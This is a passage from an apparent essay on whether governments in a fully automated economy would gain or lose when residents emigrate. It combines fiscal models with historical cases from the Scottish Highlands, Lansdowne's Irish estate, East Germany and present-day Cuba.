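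The calculation assumes that all spending on her stops when she leaves, but the police station, hospital and school stay open after a single departure. Suppose that her original cost was 12,000 for her share of such services and 2,000 in cash, and that when she leaves the state saves all of the cash but only a tenth of the service spending, or 1,200. Before automation, the state saves 3,200 and gives up 20,000 in tax, a net loss of 16,800. After automation, it saves 15,200, including the dividend, and gives up 3,000 in tax, a net gain of 12,200.

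| Effect of one departure on the state each year | All spending on her stops | Only a tenth of her services cost is saved |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | Loses 6,000 | Loses 16,800 |
| After automation, with a dividend for residents only | Gains 23,000 | Gains 12,200 |
| After automation, with no dividend or one she keeps abroad | Gains 11,000 | Gains 200 |

The last row assumes that she still pays 3,000 in tax while she lives in the country, from savings if she gets no dividend. If her departure barely reduces the cost of services, the state's balance is almost unchanged. Whether the state gains when she leaves then depends mainly on whether she loses the dividend by emigrating, which legislators could decide either way.

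If many people leave after automation, the state can close schools and hospitals, so it would save more per person than if one person left, and the saving would move towards the figure in the left-hand column. Full automation should also make services cheaper for those who stay, since machines would do most of the teaching and nursing. If her services cost 2,000 instead of 12,000, the gain of 23,000 would shrink to 13,000, nearly all of it from the dividend.

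### Loss, indifference and gain

A government that loses money when people leave may still mistreat them. Suppose it wants to seize the nurse's house, which would bring it 4,000 a year whether or not she stayed in the country. If it values her only for her net contribution of 6,000, L is 1.5, and a credible threat to leave protects the house. If her net contribution were 2,000, L would be 0.5, and the government would take the house even if she left as a result, because it would gain more from the house than it lost from her departure.

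When people's net contribution is zero, the government has no fiscal reason to close the border, to improve conditions so that they stay, or to push them out. They can leave freely, but they gain nothing by threatening to leave.

If the government spends 23,000 a year more on her than she pays in tax, it gains when she leaves and might pay her to go or drive her out. But it could also cut her dividend, which is usually simpler than getting someone to emigrate. Each cut reduces what it would save if she left. If it cut her support below the 3,000 she paid in tax, it would again lose money when she left, for as long as her savings lasted.

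This complicates the prediction in *The Intelligence Curse* that states would stop spending on people. A government that had already stopped would save little when people left. Governments that still supported their people well, presumably because laws or voters obliged them to, would save the most. Those laws and voters might also protect people from being driven out, but that protection would come mostly from people's political voice rather than their ability to leave.

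### Whether people would still matter as customers

A common objection is that an automated economy would still need people to buy what it produced. If companies replaced their workers, they would lose their customers, so they would stop before replacing too many, and a government would want its consumers to stay in the country.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show why companies might not stop automating. Ten identical firms, for example, might pay each worker 50,000 a year and be able to replace each one with AI for 15,000. A dismissed worker recovers 30 per cent of her lost income from new work or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Each dismissal therefore costs the ten firms together 17,500 in sales. The firm that dismisses her bears only a tenth of that, or 1,750, and saves 35,000 in labour costs. Every firm has the same incentive, even if all of them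 can foresee the lost sales. With these numbers, some automation is worthwhile for the firms as a group, but if each additional task is harder to automate than the last, ten competing firms automate almost twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

In the basic model, firm owners spend none of their income on the firms' products. This assumption is strong, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing it does not remove the problem.

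A government can take account of lost sales better than a single firm can, because it can consider the whole economy. But a customer is valuable to a country only if she brings purchasing power that it would not otherwise have, as a retiree living on a foreign pension does. A resident living on a state dividend spends money that the state could have spent itself or left with the taxpayers who supplied it. If she left, local shop owners would lose sales, and they might lobby to keep her, but the loss of her spending would not make the country as a whole poorer. She could also keep buying its exports from abroad.

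Drago and Laine add that production can serve purposes other than household consumption. States want military power, and rich owners may want to colonise Mars. As people stopped earning, much of the economy could run "in loops that avoid human consumers entirely". The objection that the economy would still need people as consumers would hold only if ordinary people had purchasing power of their own, such as shares in AI companies, which they could take with them if they left.

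### Whether a rich state would care about the saving

Full automation might make a state so rich that supporting its residents would take only a small share of its revenue. If it collected a million a year per resident, saving 23,000 on each would amount to 2.3 per cent of its revenue. A government might easily decide that a saving of that size was not worth the trouble or the shame of driving people out.

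*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) gives this reply some support. In its model, AI can do all work, but computing power remains scarce, so people keep earning wages. Average wages are even higher than before if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. These assumptions are milder than full automation. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing power while wages level off, so labour's share of income approaches zero. A resident might still pay 20,000 in taxes and cost the state 14,000, so the state would still lose 6,000 if she left. But the loss would be only 0.6 per cent of revenue per resident if that revenue were a million.

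Whether the saving stays trivial depends on how governments adjust their spending as the economy grows. Bastani and colleagues show how much this matters even with modest automation. Cash benefits keep their share of the economy if they rise with output, but shrink as a share if they rise only with prices or wages. A dividend fixed at today's value would eventually cost a rich state almost nothing. One set at a fifth of national output would remain that large a share however rich the country became, so the government would still have an incentive to have fewer people to pay.

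Drago and Laine give another reason for doubt in *The Intelligence Curse*, which is that wealth does not end rivalry between states. A government that feared a neighbour might want all the resources it could get for its defence. They point out that geopolitical tensions have recently risen even though the world has never been richer.

The reply is still plausible as an account of why a rich government might leave people alone, but it gives them no bargaining power.

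### Skills that stay scarce

Some people might keep skills that machines could not easily replace. Restrepo expects people to keep doing a few kinds of work, perhaps live performance, hospitality and crafts. In his model, these jobs are not automated because the economy can grow without more of them and computing power is more useful elsewhere. They pay less than it would cost to automate them, since otherwise employers would use machines instead. If 300,000 worth of computing could do a year of a surgeon's work, no employer would pay her much more than that. If she emigrated, the state would lose at most the tax on her pay and the cost of replacing her.

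Her position might be much stronger during the transition. When AI can do nearly everything in a field except one essential task, the people who can do that task may earn a large premium until machines can do it too. During that time, a government would have good reason to keep them from leaving, but no added reason to treat other residents better.

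## How rulers treated emigration when people were useful and when they were not

If rulers judge emigration by what people bring in and what they cost, their view of it should change when that balance changes. Many European governments changed their view in the first half of the nineteenth century, a shift the political scientist Aristide Zolberg called the "exit revolution". According to *Leaving matters* (de Haas and Vezzoli, 2011), states from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century regarded their people as a supply of workers and recruits, and put up barriers to stop them from leaving. Then populations grew, industry spread and urban poverty increased, and governments began to see emigration as a relief. By about 1850, migration was controlled mainly by the countries that received migrants, above all those in North America.

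The exceptions also fit this explanation. Britain encouraged poor and unskilled people to go but discouraged skilled workers from leaving for good. Until 1824, British law prohibited artisans from emigrating, according to *The Politics of Exit* (Green, 2005). French officials worried about having too few people, and when departures were reported to be rising in the 1820s and 1830s, the interior minister feared losing potential soldiers. In the same years, a British parliamentary committee that feared overpopulation recommended emigration as a cure for poverty.

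But so much else changed in Europe over these centuries that the effect of usefulness is hard to isolate by looking at whole states. The effect is clearer where the same rulers dealt with different kinds of people, or where prices changed within a generation.

### Highland landlords and the price of kelp

Around 1800, many landlords in the Scottish Highlands and Islands were anxious to keep their tenants. Some made money from kelp, the ash of burnt seaweed used to make glass and soap, and needed many workers to gather and burn the seaweed. Auer, in *Emigration*, puts most weight on the landlords' fear of losing cheap labour. Cameron (1971), in *A study of the factors that assisted and directed Scottish emigration*, adds that landlords remembered the clan system, in which a chief took pride in the number of his followers, that Britain needed soldiers for its wars with France, and that many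 people hoped fishing and manufacturing would develop in the region.

A few landlords reacted to the threat of emigration as Turgot would have hoped. The Duke of Gordon and at least two others lowered rents to keep people on their land. After 450 people on the Earl of Breadalbane's estates asked the government to help them get to Canada, the earl's agent reported in 1817 that rents on the estates had come down by 20 to 25 per cent. The agent expected most of the petitioners to change their minds when they heard. Times were hard everywhere after the war, so the earl might have had to lower his rents anyway.

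Other landlords tried to make leaving harder. The Highland Society of Scotland, whose members included many influential landowners, produced three reports on emigration in 1802 and 1803 and asked the government to regulate passenger ships. Parliament responded in June 1803 with the Passenger Vessels Act, which limited ships to one passenger for every two tons of burden and required them to carry a fixed quantity of food for each passenger. The penalty was £50. The price of a passage to Canada had been £3 or £4, and in some cases it rose to £10 or more.

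The Society said it only wanted to protect the emigrants' health and lives. The Earl of Selkirk, a Scottish peer who organised settlements in British North America, doubted this in an 1805 book (one chapter is online as Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*). The Society had called seven pounds of meat a week "absolutely necessary" for each passenger. Selkirk replied that the rule would apply even to infants, and that one survey of the Highlands had found farming families who ate less than five pounds a year. Parliament settled for about three pounds a week. The act also allotted a baby as much space as a grown man, so a shipload of families would get nearly double the room the government gave its soldiers at sea.

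Selkirk saw no purpose in such rules except to make the passage more expensive. He wrote that many people were openly delighted that the act would leave tenants "at the mercy of their superiors". But he did not expect the act to stop many tenants from leaving. Emigrants usually paid their fares by selling their livestock, and the Society itself estimated that even poor families had about £10 left over. Selkirk thought the higher fares would use up this money, so people would still go but arrive as beggars.

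Selkirk wanted settlers for his colonies, so he was not neutral, but some of the people affected agreed with him. In 1816, more than a hundred families from the counties of Inverness and Ross complained to the Colonial Office that "interested people" had obtained the act to keep them from emigrating.

Cameron has no doubt that the act made the crossing safer, and conditions on earlier ships had often been appalling. A landlord could sincerely want safer ships and also want to keep his tenants, so we can't tell from the events of 1803 which motive mattered more. There is clearer evidence from 1811, when J. N. Macleod, a local landowner, asked customs officials to stop a ship that was taking on emigrants at Loch Bracadale in Skye and suggested calling out the militia. The ship was breaking a rule about where passengers could board, but Cameron thinks Macleod mainly wanted to keep people on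 his estates.

In the 1820s the prices of kelp and cattle collapsed, after thousands of soldiers had come home from the wars. Auer reports that landlords began to see emigration as an answer to overpopulation and pressed the government to help. In 1827 Parliament removed the restrictions that had begun with the 1803 act. The voyage was still unsafe, and Parliament passed another passenger act the following year. The landlords' change of position suggests that concern for passengers had not been their main motive in 1803.

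Cameron describes a slower change, in which most Highland landlords still opposed emigration just after 1815 and most had accepted it by 1840. This was partly because many estates in the north-west were sold in the late 1830s and early 1840s to people who did not want to support a growing number of dependants. Crop failures in 1836 and 1837 also made it much harder to believe that the land could feed everyone.

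The spread of population theory among landlords is another possible explanation, but it fits the evidence poorly. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus discussed emigration as the "natural and obvious remedy" for overpopulation, though he doubted that it would help for long. Ideas like his gave landlords a vocabulary, and by the 1820s they were calling their tenants "redundant". But the essay first came out in 1798, five years before the act, so landlords who had read it might have been expected to oppose the act. The theory also cannot explain why landlords disagreed at the time. W. Porter, who reported to the British Fisheries Society on emigration in 1802, noticed that landlords who hoped to earn more by replacing people with sheep did not object to emigration. They lived in the same region as the kelp landlords and could read the same books, but they did not need the labour.

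### Unwanted, but not yet expensive

Highland landlords paid very little towards emigration for years after they began to support it. Sir Hugh Innes, the main landowner in the parish of Lochalsh, suggested in the 1820s that the government should help people there to emigrate. When a parliamentary committee asked him in 1826 what the local landlords would contribute, he said they were unlikely to give any money.

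The law on poor relief helps to explain this. In Scotland only the old, the sick and orphans had a regular claim to support, and most of the money came from voluntary church collections. A healthy tenant without work had no legal right to relief. According to figures Cameron cites, relief in 1840 cost 1s 3d per head of population in Scotland and nearly 6s in England. Many Highland landlords felt obliged to buy oatmeal in a famine, but in an ordinary year a tenant they did not need cost them little beyond the use of the land. Like a government whose residents make no net fiscal contribution, they had little reason to keep people or to pay for their departure.

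The landlords became more willing to pay for emigration as the expected cost of keeping people rose. In 1841 several witnesses told Parliament that landlords would pay a third of the cost of emigration if someone else paid the rest. After the potato crop failed again in 1846, a charitable board fed much of the region, but it closed in 1851 and left the landlords to support their tenants alone. Cameron believes that talk of a legal right to relief for the able-bodied poor also made landlords eager to be rid of them. In July 1851 Parliament offered landlords cheap loans to pay for emigration. A new emigration society began work the next year, with landlords paying a third of the fares, and one landlord wrote that it would be "absolute insanity" to miss the chance.

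### A year in the workhouse or a passage to America

During the famine that began in Ireland in 1845, the British government shifted most of the cost of relief to landlords, who paid through the poor rates, a local property tax that funded the workhouses. Landlords whose tenants could not pay rent therefore also had to pay for their food.

The third Marquess of Lansdowne, a minister in several British cabinets, owned a large mountainous estate around Kenmare in County Kerry. About 12,800 people lived there before the famine, most of them extremely poor. Anbinder (2002), in *From Famine to Five Points*, estimates that between 1,000 and 1,700 of them had died by the end of 1849. Lansdowne had not been a harsh landlord. Even John O'Sullivan, a local priest who disliked him, admitted that his rents were reasonable and he did not evict tenants who were years behind on rent.

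In November 1850 Lansdowne's new agent, William Steuart Trench, went to England with a calculation. About 3,000 people from the estate were receiving relief in the workhouse. Supporting them would cost at least £5 each a year, or £15,000 in total, and the estate was worth barely £10,000 a year. The rates had to be paid before Lansdowne could keep any rent, so he could expect no income from the estate for years. Outside grants had helped to pay for the workhouse until then, but Trench warned that these could not continue. Shipping all 3,000 people to America would be a one-time cost of £13,000 to £14,000. Lansdowne immediately gave him £8,000.

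Accounts differ about the price of a passage. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, gives £5 in its notes to a radio documentary, but this is the amount Trench allowed for keeping a person in the workhouse for a year. His estimate for the journey works out at between £4 6s and £4 14s a head, including clothes and a little money on landing. The actual cost was lower. Anbinder reports that Lansdowne had spent £9,500 by the end of 1851, when about 3,000 people had gone. This comes to about £3 3s each, less than the cost of eight months in the workhouse.

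The number of emigrants also varies between accounts, mostly because they cover different periods. According to estate records that Anbinder cites, 1,700 people left for New York between December 1850 and March 1851, and another 1,300 left for Quebec by the end of 1851. Trench claimed in his memoirs that 3,500 went in little more than a year, which the records do not support. *Assisted Emigration*, an online article, gives more than 3,900 for 1851 to 1855. *The diaspora in microcosm*, an Irish Times review of Gerard Lyne's history of the estate, gives a similar total of nearly 4,000 for the early 1850s. The best estimate is therefore about 3,000 in the first thirteen months and a little under 4,000 by 1855.

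Emigration did save Lansdowne money. In 1850 the workhouse held 2,500 people from two of the estate's parishes, and by 1853 it held 14. Lansdowne also got land back. The number of tenants on the estate fell from 1,640 to 1,105 in 1850 and 1851 alone, which let Trench combine small holdings into larger farms.

Trench told Lansdowne that emigration would be better for the tenants as well as cheaper, and both sides do seem to have gained. By Trench's account, only about fifty people in the workhouse turned the offer down. Ellen Holland, who accepted, became a washerwoman in New York and had $110 in the bank thirty months after she landed. Anbinder found that such savings were not unusual among the Lansdowne emigrants. But the alternative was an overcrowded workhouse in which hundreds had died, so the tenants' eagerness to go is weak evidence that Lansdowne treated them well.

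Trench's spending suggests that his first concern was cost. He gave clothing to at most 226 of the 1,700 people he sent to New York, and 1,350 had only the ship's ration of a pound of flour or meal a day to eat on a winter crossing. He conceded in private that the complaints were partly true, but wrote that doing better "would have cost thousands more". Two New York newspapers then reported on the starving arrivals and named Lansdowne. When the reports reached Ireland, Trench raised his spending on supplies from about 9 pence to about 17 shillings for each emigrant. The improvement came because Lansdowne, a prominent Liberal politician, had a reputation to lose, and not because the tenants had any means of forcing it.

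The emigrants' ages also differed from those of people who left Ireland in the usual way. In a sample of ordinary Irish passengers to New York, 74 per cent were between 17 and 35 years old and only 4 per cent were over 35. On a ship of Lansdowne's tenants, the figures were 37 and 20 per cent. People who pay their own way abroad tend to be those who can expect to earn a living there, and they are often the people whose loss would hurt their country most. Lansdowne paid for whole families from the workhouse, including the children and the old.

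### The people East Germany kept and the people it let go

The East German state came to decide case by case who could emigrate, and it kept records. After the country was founded in 1949, the communist government at first let people leave freely, partly to be rid of former Nazis. About 2.7 million people, roughly 15 per cent of the population, left over the next dozen years, and the young and well educated were especially likely to go. Planners warned that the losses endangered industrial development. The exodus also embarrassed a government that claimed to be building a better society than West Germany's. In 1961 the government built the Berlin Wall.

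The government still allowed some legal emigration after the Wall went up. It let out about 25,000 people a year from 1962 to 1988, whereas an average of more than 200,000 a year had left before. Under this policy of selective emigration, it let some citizens leave and held others back. Far more people left with permission than escaped without it.

Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, studied how East German officials chose who could leave. They drew a random sample of 600 files from a list of 27,856 on East Berliners from the 1980s. Of the 600, 540 were emigration applications. The files ran to more than 20,000 pages. Privacy rules did not allow copying, so research assistants read each file in the archive and recorded the applicant's age group, occupation, reasons for leaving and any political activity the officials had noted. Because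 the sample includes people the state refused, it can show what the officials wanted, whereas a list of successful emigrants would show only who left.

Officials approved 29 per cent of first applications. Michel and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each characteristic changed the chance of approval, controlling for the other characteristics, the year and the length of the file. They controlled for length because a longer file could reflect a closer investigation, which might turn up more opposition. They estimated the chance of punishment in the same way, counting an applicant as punished if the state imprisoned her or placed her under surveillance because she had applied.

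| Comparison | Chance of approval | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 and younger applicants | Just over 60 per cent, against about 25 per cent | Much lower for those over 60 |
| Professionals and the unemployed | More than halved for professionals | 18.2 points lower for professionals |
| Active opponents and others | 11.9 points higher for opponents | 15.5 points higher for opponents |
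| Most threatening opponents and people with no record of opposition | 20 points higher for opponents | 23.3 points higher for opponents |

The results for pensioners and professionals are what we would expect if the state weighed what it would lose by letting each group leave. Pensioners no longer worked, and West Germany accepted every East German as a citizen. Professionals were hard to replace. In some files, officials refused to let doctors and nurses leave because patients would suffer. Professionals were also less likely to be punished for applying, presumably because the state wanted them to stay at work.

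These estimates are less certain than they look. Fewer than forty first applicants (about 7 per cent) were over 60, and fewer than thirty (about 5 per cent) were professionals. The estimate for professionals relies on a trend across four occupational classes, from the unemployed to professionals, and most applicants were in the middle two. Michel and colleagues also expected the state to hold on to graduates and people in important industries, but after they controlled for occupation, neither education nor industry made a clear difference. The sample covers only East Berlin. Still, written policy is consistent with the estimates at least for pensioners, whom the government had begun to let emigrate by the early 1970s.

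### Opponents as a cost

The government had a political reason for giving active opponents a better chance of leaving, even though many were of working age and the state could have used their labour. In 1976 the interior minister said privately that hostile people who kept applying should be allowed to go, to limit the damage to the state. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi (the secret police), applied the same reasoning to political prisoners, but in terms similar to Trench's. He complained that they were eating the state's food, and added, "I have to think economically for our country!"

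In Clark and colleagues' game, the value of keeping a citizen can include her political support. But a theory in which every motive counts as usefulness can explain any decision after the fact, so it is better to separate economic usefulness from political motives. The treatment of pensioners and professionals reflected what they produced and cost, while the treatment of opponents reflected what they might do. Full automation would remove most of the economic reasons for keeping people, but a government could still fear its critics as much as before.

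Because the government let opponents go, anyone who wanted to leave could improve their chances by joining the opposition. Michel and colleagues argue that this is why the government punished opponents as well as releasing them, since only people determined to go would put up with interrogations, the loss of a job or prison. In their data, opposition raised the chance of approval almost three times as much for people on their fourth or later application as for those on their first. When the government relaxed its policy in 1984 and released tens of thousands of people, applications quadrupled, and it soon tightened the rules again.

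Even behind the Wall, some people who wanted to emigrate won concessions from a government that preferred to keep them. Officials usually began by pressing applicants to withdraw, and they might offer better housing or a better job. One family applied in 1986 and withdrew as soon as it had a new home. Applicants who gave economic reasons for leaving were less likely to get permission, perhaps because they were the easiest to buy off.

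Such concessions were small compared with the Wall. The East German government badly needed its workers, and for most of them the main result was that they could not leave. The Highland landlords of 1803 had also responded to their tenants' value by trying to make leaving more expensive, though a few lowered rents. In both places, rulers wanted to keep useful people, but they treated them better mainly when they could not easily keep them by force or by making departure expensive.

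### Landlords, states and who pays

A landlord's interests are narrower than a state's. When a Highland family moved to Glasgow, its landlord lost tenants, but Britain kept the family and might gain factory workers. The landlord did not collect taxes on wages or have to defend the country. He could therefore want people to leave even when the state had reason to keep them. In the early 1840s, Lord John Russell told the House of Commons that Parliament was not bound to remove everyone "whom the landlords declare to be a burden upon their lands".

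The British government did not oppose sending poor people abroad. In the 1820s Robert Wilmot Horton, a politician at the Colonial Office, promoted plans to settle them in the colonies, which a critic called "shovelling out paupers". But Green notes that cost kept the government's direct spending on emigration low, and historians disagree about whether the shovelling ever really happened. From 1834, English parishes could borrow money to send their poor overseas. Slightly more than 25,000 people left this way by 1860, about a thousand a year. De Haas and Vezzoli mention one reason for parishes to hold back, which is that they received less state assistance when they had fewer poor people. This reduced what a parish gained by sending them away.

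In each of these British and Irish cases, the push to get people out came from whoever was paying to support them or expected to have to soon. Ideas about population and compassion for the poor were widely shared and made emigration respectable, but the cost of support explains much better why Highland landlords refused to contribute in 1826 and agreed to in the 1840s, and why Trench easily persuaded Lansdowne in 1850.

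The East German state was the main employer, controlled most housing and paid the pensions, so it bore the costs and received the benefits of each resident much as Lansdowne had. Unlike him, it could also build a wall, imprison people who applied to leave and decide whom to release.

A fully automated state that supported its residents with income from machines would also bear their cost and control the border. Lansdowne's offer and East Germany's treatment of pensioners suggest that such a state would let people leave easily and might pay some of them to go. The two cases are a weaker guide for a democracy, because Lansdowne's tenants could not vote him out and East Germans had no free elections.

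## What departures do to protest and politics at home

Lansdowne and the East German officials weighed what they would gain or lose from each departure. Departures also change how the people who stay behave. When neighbours and colleagues leave in large numbers, those who remain learn that many others are unhappy too, and some who stay start to protest. But the people who leave are often the ones who would have led the protests, so their departure weakens the opposition. Emigrants who have settled abroad send home money and ideas about how a country could be run.

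The balance among these effects varies widely. In 1989 mass emigration helped topple the East German leadership within two months. Cuba has lost between an eighth and a quarter of its people since 2020, but the same party still rules.

### From the Hungarian border to Leipzig

In June 1953 half a million East Germans revolted and Soviet troops put them down. According to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the country had no more mass demonstrations until 1989.

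The change began in Hungary, whose reformist government started removing the barbed wire along its Austrian border in May 1989. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) describes what followed. In August, 661 East Germans fled across the border during a "Pan-European Picnic", and thousands more took refuge in West German embassies in Eastern Europe. On 11 September, Hungary ended its agreement with East Germany and let all East Germans through, and 15,000 reached the West within three days.

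Two weeks later, on 25 September, people in Leipzig held the first of thirteen Monday demonstrations. They gathered after the weekly service at the Nikolaikirche, a Protestant church. On 2 October police violently broke up a crowd of 25,000. A week later 70,000 people came, and 120,000 came on 16 October. Two days later, Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, had to resign. Turnout in Leipzig peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, when about 10,000 people a day were leaving the country. On 9 November the government announced that its citizens could travel freely, and that night crowds climbed onto the Berlin Wall.

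The departures also damaged the economy directly. Hospitals, factories and public transport stopped or ran with great difficulty, and the army units the government sent in could not replace the missing workers. Bleiker cites an estimate that every 10,000 emigrants cost the economy ten billion marks in lost work, or a million marks each.

The leadership soon changed its tone. On 2 October the party's newspaper ran a commentary telling readers to shed no tears for those who left. Ten days later, on its front page, the Politburo, the party's top committee, declared that "socialism needs everybody". Egon Krenz, Honecker's successor, called the departures a great bloodletting.

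### Why leaving and protest grew together

Hirschman's original theory treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives, so that more of one meant less of the other. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at the University of Leipzig who watched the 1989 demonstrations at close range, pointed out that both had increased at the same time that year. Hirschman (1993) revised his account in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. He still thought that exit had usually weakened voice in the past, but in 1989 the departures brought two groups onto the streets. One wanted permission to leave and chanted "We want out", while the other wanted to reform the country from within and had the slogan "We're staying here".

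Activists in Leipzig later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean "we're staying although we don't like it" or "you won't get rid of us". The second meaning was awkward for a government that had spent years getting rid of its critics by letting them emigrate. The two groups did not see themselves as allies, and in early September a West Berlin newspaper reported that they were marching separately.

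It also mattered that people left in full view. A bishop whom Hirschman quotes complained that the emigrants of 1984 had gone secretly and silently. In 1989 emigrants filled embassies and special trains, and anyone whose television received West German channels could watch them arrive.

Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point. People in a police state hide their opinions, so each may think she is almost alone in hers. When thousands of families abandon their homes and jobs, everyone can see how widespread the discontent is, even though nobody has organised anything. Pfaff suggests that people rise against a regime that controls them tightly only when something outside the political system triggers an uprising, as the departures did in East Germany.

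"Only" may be too strong. Czechoslovakia's communist government fell a few weeks later without an exodus of its own citizens, although news from East Germany may have been the outside trigger. Soviet restraint had also made protest safer throughout the region.

East Germany was also a special case, because it could not survive open borders. Polish and Hungarian communists could let people travel and still have a country to govern. East Germany was the poorer half of a divided nation, and West Germany accepted its people as citizens. In the free election of March 1990, the sister party of West Germany's ruling Christian Democrats won 40.9 per cent of the vote after promising rapid unification, and by October the East German state no longer existed.

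This limits what other countries can learn from the East German revolution of 1989. The people who marched in Leipzig were those who had not left, so the revolution is good evidence that departures can set off protest, but much weaker evidence that an exodus would bring down a state whose citizens had no second homeland next door.

### When too many people leave

Departures can encourage protest only if enough people remain to take part. In a 2003 article, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German counties and found that more emigration went with more protest up to a point, and with less protest beyond it. They argue that the first departures show how unhappy people are, while later ones break up the groups of friends and colleagues through which people decide to march.

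A small model by Lohmann can be used to show how protest might collapse, though she built it for another purpose. Ten people live under a bad regime, which falls if at least three of them revolt. Its fall is worth 1 to each of them, including those who stayed at home. Each person's cost of taking part is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she knows only her own. She should take part if her cost is lower than the chance that exactly two of the other nine will, because only then does her presence decide the outcome. If C is the highest cost at which people still take part, it must satisfy

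C = 36 C² (1 − C)⁷

One solution is C = 0, where nobody revolts because nobody expects anyone else to. The most hopeful solution is about 0.28, meaning each person has a 28 per cent chance of taking part.

Suppose some of the ten emigrate and the regime still falls only if three people revolt. Lohmann does not consider this case, but the same method gives the following results, again for the most hopeful solution.

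| People who remain | Chance that each takes part | Chance that the regime falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 7 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 6 | 32 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, the first few departures make those who stay slightly more willing to act, because each is more likely to be needed. The regime is still safer because fewer people remain. When the fifth person leaves, protest stops, although the other five are as unhappy as before. The model leaves out how departures reveal other people's discontent, which made protest grow in East Germany.

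### The safety valve

In *Emigration and Collective Action* (2019), the political scientist Emily Sellars also argues that opportunities to emigrate can undermine protest. If she is right, autocrats have a reason to let discontented people leave. Yet by one count, 79 per cent of today's autocracies restrict foreign travel to some extent, compared with 4 per cent of democracies.

Michael Miller and Margaret Peters offered an explanation in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020), using fifty years of data on migration between pairs of countries. Because a government's own policy affects how many people leave, they used only geography and economic conditions to estimate how many people would emigrate and where they would go. Autocracies with more expected economic emigration survived longer and restricted emigration less. But autocracies whose emigrants mostly went to democracies were more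 likely to become democratic, and their rulers restricted emigration more. This evidence suggests that emigration acts as a safety valve for autocrats as long as emigrants do not learn too much about democracy and pass it on to people at home.

East Germany's experience in the 1980s shows another way the safety valve can fail. The government relaxed its rules on exit permits in late 1983, under pressure from the Soviet Union and from West Germany, which was lending it money. Over the next two years, about 65,000 more people left than would have at the old rate. Officials saw a chance to get rid of criminals and opponents for good. Lueders (2025), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, tested whether this worked by comparing crime before and after the wave in counties with high and low emigration in 1984.

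It worked at first. A year later, ordinary crime had fallen by about 6 per cent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others, attempts to cross the border illegally by about 15 per cent, and other political crimes by about 13 per cent. But from 1987 attempted crossings rose sharply, and over the whole period after the reform they increased by more than 200 per cent in the high-emigration counties relative to the others. Petitions about exit permits rose by about half.

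Emigrants gave their relatives at home a reason to apply and someone in the West to help them. The emigrants' neighbours had also seen that breaking the law could help a person get a permit. An internal government report estimated that each permitted departure produced one or two new applicants. Stricter border controls might also explain the increase, but Lueders found no sign that controls had tightened in these years.

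The fall in ordinary crime is less certain because it disappears when Lueders measures crime per head, so these counties may have had fewer crimes because they had fewer people. There was no lasting change in political crimes unrelated to the border. The 1984 wave made more people want to leave but, judging by these records, did not make more of them oppose the government in other ways. Five years later, the desire to leave helped bring people out to protest in Leipzig.

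### Cuba from Mariel to 2026

Cuba's government has several times responded to unrest by letting people leave. In April 1980, after about 10,000 people crowded into the Peruvian embassy in Havana, Fidel Castro let anyone who wanted to leave do so from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 left for Florida by boat over the next six months. In August 1994, after the largest street protest in Havana since the revolution, Castro stopped the coastguard from blocking departures, and about 35,000 people put to sea on rafts and small boats. No wider revolt followed in either year.

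The present exodus is far larger. Will Freeman's *Inside Cuba's Mass Exodus* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the number who have left since 2020 at between 1.6 million, according to Cuban officials, and 2.75 million, according to the independent demographer Juan Carlos Albizu-Campos. In July 2021 Cubans protested in towns across the island, and the government jailed hundreds. That November Nicaragua, an ally of the Cuban government, stopped requiring visas from Cubans, which opened a land route to the United States. Freeman interviewed nine emigrants and more than a dozen people on the island. One emigrant, a biologist who had lost her job in a state laboratory and could not reliably feed herself, left after the authorities jailed friends who had protested.

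The number of people still on the island is just as uncertain. Official figures in Diario Libre's *Cerca de 250,000 personas emigraron de Cuba en 2025, según cifras oficiales* (2026) show that Cuba lost 245,264 people through migration in 2025 and had 9.43 million left. *Cuba's Shrinking Population* (Sanchez, 2026) cites an independent estimate of 8.03 million. People were still leaving in October 2026, when the novelist Leonardo Padura described families with children queuing at Havana airport every day for flights to Guyana. *Cuban Exodus* (Lopez, 2026) reports that they had no plans to return.

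East Germany lost about 2 per cent of its people to emigration in 1989, and its government fell. Cuba lost about 2.5 per cent in 2025, even on the official figures, but its government did not fall.

One likely reason is that Cuba does not try to stop people from leaving. Týden.cz's *Kubu opustilo loni na čtvrt milionu lidí, populace se výrazně zmenšuje* (2026) contrasts Cuba with the communist governments of Eastern Europe on this point, and adds that Cuba has tried to negotiate legal routes with the United States. Cubans who want to go can buy a ticket without having to occupy an embassy or demonstrate for the right to travel, so Havana has had nothing like the crowds that chanted "We want out" in Leipzig. Cuba's departures have also been spread over five years, while most of East Germany's came within a few months.

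This policy hurts the Cuban government badly. Freeman describes a farm east of Havana that once employed 200 people and now has two dozen, half of them over sixty. The manager has money to hire more workers but cannot find them. Public services are failing partly because so many teachers, doctors and nurses have left. But the government also benefits from the money emigrants send to their families, an important source of income for the country, and probably from a quieter population. In June 2026 President Miguel Díaz-Canel played down the exodus by saying that young people everywhere emigrate most because they have more energy and "more rebelliousness" (Flores 2026, *Díaz-Canel Downplays Cuban Exodus*). If he is right about who is leaving, fewer of the people likely to oppose his government remain in Cuba.

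Freeman suggests that Cuba's ageing society may no longer be able to produce mass protests like those of 2021. This is plausible, but the experience of one country isn't enough to prove it. Cubans who stayed also saw what happened to those protesters, and fear of prison could keep them quiet even if nobody had emigrated.

### Sweden's emigrants and the labour movement

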